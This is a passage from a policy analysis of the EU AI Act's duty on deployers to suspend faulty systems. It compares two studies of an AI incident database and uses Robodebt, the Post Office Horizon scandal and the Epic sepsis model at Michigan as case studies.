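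In 273 of the 972 cases, one model classified the stop as unused and the other classified it as missing. A typical difficult case involved an operator that could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. Article 26(5) is aimed at such operators, and requires them to use the means they already have of stopping a system, though it gives them no new ones.

### How reliable the figures are

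The models agreed in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These scores are low partly because most incidents fall into one category. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five.

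The 80% figure still looks sound as a description of the database. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6% had no stop. The split between missing authority and missing technology is less certain because Perez gives no agreement figure for it.

A bigger limitation is that the database contains only publicly reported incidents, so the study cannot show what share of faulty systems organisations stop.

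### Why another study found more withdrawals

Mumtaz and colleagues used the same database and found signs of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of incidents, nearly three times Perez's share. They started with 1,365 records, kept relevant ones from 2020 to 2026, and excluded cases of deliberate misuse, misinformation and scams, which left 480. They searched the reports and other data for signs of compliance with nine provisions from the AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary framework by NIST, the American standards agency.

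Two differences probably explain much of the gap. Mumtaz and colleagues excluded deliberate misuse, which removed many cases where no responsible operator existed to withdraw the system. They also counted late withdrawals, and note that most withdrawals came after the harm and under outside pressure. Some of their 57.5% may also be false matches, since a keyword search can pick up a report that only calls for a suspension. The two studies are compatible if organisations often withdraw a harmful system eventually but seldom in time to interrupt the harm.

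Mumtaz and colleagues also looked for the monitoring that the AI Act requires of providers and found no evidence of it in 77.1% of incidents. They found no evidence of a report in 82.9% of the incidents to which they applied the reporting duty. They label these cases "non-compliant", but the provider's duties did not yet apply to high-risk systems, and companies rarely publish their monitoring records.

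The paper reports that organisations appeared to meet the monitoring requirement at least partly in 87.5% of the 24 incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of the other incidents. It warns that the group is small and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. The comparison is also partly circular, because compliance with the monitoring requirement was coded partly from how the incident was detected, so internal detection itself counted towards compliance. The result is therefore weak evidence that monitoring leads organisations to comply with other duties.

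Neither study follows a warning through an organisation. For that, individual cases are more useful.

### Robodebt: years of warnings

Australia ran a debt recovery scheme now known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. It was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare because they had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, they had to either show that they had not under-reported it or repay part of their benefit.

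Suppose someone was unemployed for 13 fortnights, correctly reported no income while claiming benefits, and then earned A$26,000 over the next 13. Averaging would assign them A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so the scheme would count A$13,000 as unreported income from the time they were on benefits.

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the relevant law. A Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, reported on both departments in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* records many warnings, including these:

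| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Human Services' own analysis found that over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual result. Social Services lawyers advised that averaging might not comply with the law | Human Services removed references to averaging from the proposal, and the Cabinet's budget committee approved it |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisor, a help desk and more senior managers | An automated online version began in July |
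| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services requested legal advice on averaging | The Royal Commission found that the permanent head, Kathryn Campbell, had the work stopped |
| March 2017 | A tribunal decided in one case that averaging was unlawful | The department did not appeal, but continued averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful | The department never had the advice finalised |
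| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaging was unlawful | The government announced the end of debts based solely on averaging eight weeks later |

Taylor tried again in January 2017, telling Campbell she was "being misled" after Campbell emailed staff to say that the department had not changed how it assessed income, The Canberra Times reports. Campbell later testified that she had not read all of Taylor's documents and had passed them to the relevant line area, according to The Northern Daily Leader. That sent the complaint back towards the people responsible for the scheme rather than to the department's lawyers.

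Bannister reports in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that other employees at Centrelink, the department's benefits service, heard "over and over" that the system was working as intended. One of them, Luke Baker, was an authorised review officer. These officers could change a decision when someone challenged it, but they could not halt the scheme. Similarly, the tribunal could set aside the debts that came before it, but the department kept creating new ones.

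The department could stop the online system. It paused the system in January 2017 to fix problems with how it treated people, then restarted it. It also added a manual step before staff used averaging to calculate a debt. This put a person back into the process but left the faulty method unchanged, and in later years averaging was still used in roughly 52% to 66% of debts.

The Royal Commission concluded that stopping the scheme was "never an option" because of the focus on promised savings. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion, but the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved. It also caused severe distress, and the Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide.

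Perez counts Robodebt as a system stopped by court order. That classification is debatable, because the government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would end debts based solely on averaging, and the court made its order on 27 November. A "stop" in the data can also mean little, since this one came after more than four years.

### Would Article 26(5) have stopped Robodebt?

Robodebt was probably too simple to be an AI system under the Act, which excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. But if the department had used machine learning to estimate people's income, the system would have been high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to reclaim benefits.

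For such a system, the duty to suspend use would have applied from the first day, even if no front-line staff had raised concerns. The department's 2014 analysis already gave it reason to consider that normal use would produce many false debts, which threatened people's right to social security. Taylor's warnings in 2016 would have made the department's failure to act harder to excuse.

But Article 26(5) would have left the decision with the same managers. The department had also developed the scheme, so it would have been both provider and deployer. The only outside body it would have had to inform was the market surveillance authority, and the department's officials had strong reasons not to.

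Officials can also mislead an outside body. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined Robodebt in 2017 and accepted that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell of Human Services for misleading Social Services officers in 2015, and cleared four others, including Campbell, of corrupt conduct. SBS reported that a separate taskforce found 12 public servants, including Campbell, had breached their code of conduct.

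The AI Act would have helped more by giving Taylor another place to report her concerns. She told Campbell that she had only ever raised them in-house. Under the Act, an employee in her position could report to an authority that can order a system's withdrawal, whereas the Ombudsman could only make recommendations. A suspension in early 2017 is therefore plausible, but only if she had been willing to report outside the department and the authority had refused to accept the department's assurances.

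The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including genuine consultation with frontline staff, better ways for staff to give feedback, and a body to audit automated decisions. None would give frontline staff the power to pause a system. One would do something similar for individuals by barring the agency from pursuing a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows the agency to do so. This would protect people without anyone having to prove that the whole system is faulty.

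### Horizon: when reporting a fault looked like a confession

Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI, so the AI Act would not have covered it. It is still a useful comparison because its daily users reported faults, and the organisation in charge trusted the software over their reports.

In 1999, Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu that calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of the branches. When a bug made Horizon's figure too high, money appeared to be missing, and the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster responsible.

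The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes consequences ranging from liability for small sums to wrongful imprisonment. STV News' *Post Office Inquiry* reports that about 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, and that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives.

Reporting an unexplained shortfall could make a subpostmaster a suspect. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon gave subpostmasters no way to record that they disputed a shortfall, so they had to telephone a helpline. Those who signed accounts they believed to be wrong to keep trading risked a charge of false accounting.

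Others had better evidence that Horizon was faulty. By early 2006, Fujitsu engineers had traced false shortfalls at a branch in Falkirk, Scotland, to a bug in the system. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that its expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The inquiry concluded that the Post Office's leaders ought to have realised that Horizon was unreliable. According to *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025), they instead kept up "the fiction that its data was always accurate" while prosecuting people. In its response to the inquiry, the Post Office (2025) admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters".

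If an AI system had done a similar job by flagging subpostmasters as possible thieves, it would probably have been high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that monitors people's behaviour in work-related relationships. The Post Office would have been the deployer and Fujitsu the provider. Based on what Fujitsu's engineers said, Article 26(5) would have required the Post Office to suspend its use of the system by early 2006, provided that Fujitsu told the Post Office about the bug.

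Subpostmasters' complaints could have triggered the duty even earlier. Each subpostmaster saw only one branch, but the Post Office could have counted how many people were reporting unexplained shortfalls. The same complaint from many unrelated branches would have been reason to consider that the system was at fault. The Post Office would have missed this if it had assumed that the subpostmasters were all dishonest or careless. Article 26(5) does not specify how much weight a deployer should give its users' complaints.

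Switching Horizon off would have disrupted every branch, including those that paid out pensions and benefits. The Post Office could instead have kept using it to record transactions but stopped using the results to demand money from subpostmasters or prosecute them. This partial suspension would arguably have satisfied Article 26(5) if the remaining use was safe. It would also have been practical, because the Post Office largely stopped prosecuting subpostmasters after the 2013 advice and kept Horizon running.

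### Michigan: a committee that could switch off the alert

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic, a large medical-records company, to warn staff that a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital's clinical AI governance committee withdrew the model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, so fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis in the same way.

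The change was easy to see in the number of alerts at 24 American hospitals, where Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied the same model early in the pandemic. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though patient numbers fell by 35%, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of this increase may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and their remaining patients were sicker.

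In the EU, the model would probably count as a medical device and come under Article 26 from August 2028, if medical devices stay in Section A of Annex I. Too many false alerts can endanger patients, because busy nurses may start to ignore the real ones. A nurse's complaint, together with the daily count, would probably be enough to require suspension.

Article 26(5) would therefore have required roughly what the hospital did anyway. It would mainly have added a duty to inform Epic and the authority, either of which could have warned other hospitals using the model.

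The committee also had an easier decision than the managers behind Robodebt or Horizon. Doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis without the model, and admitting that the pandemic had disrupted it did not expose anyone to accusations of taking money unlawfully or prosecuting innocent people.

The model also failed to alert staff to some cases of sepsis, which is harder for nurses to notice than too many alerts. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined pre-pandemic admissions to the same hospital and found that the model had missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Article 26(5) would have required the hospital to act on the missed cases only once someone had compared the model's alerts with patients' eventual diagnoses.
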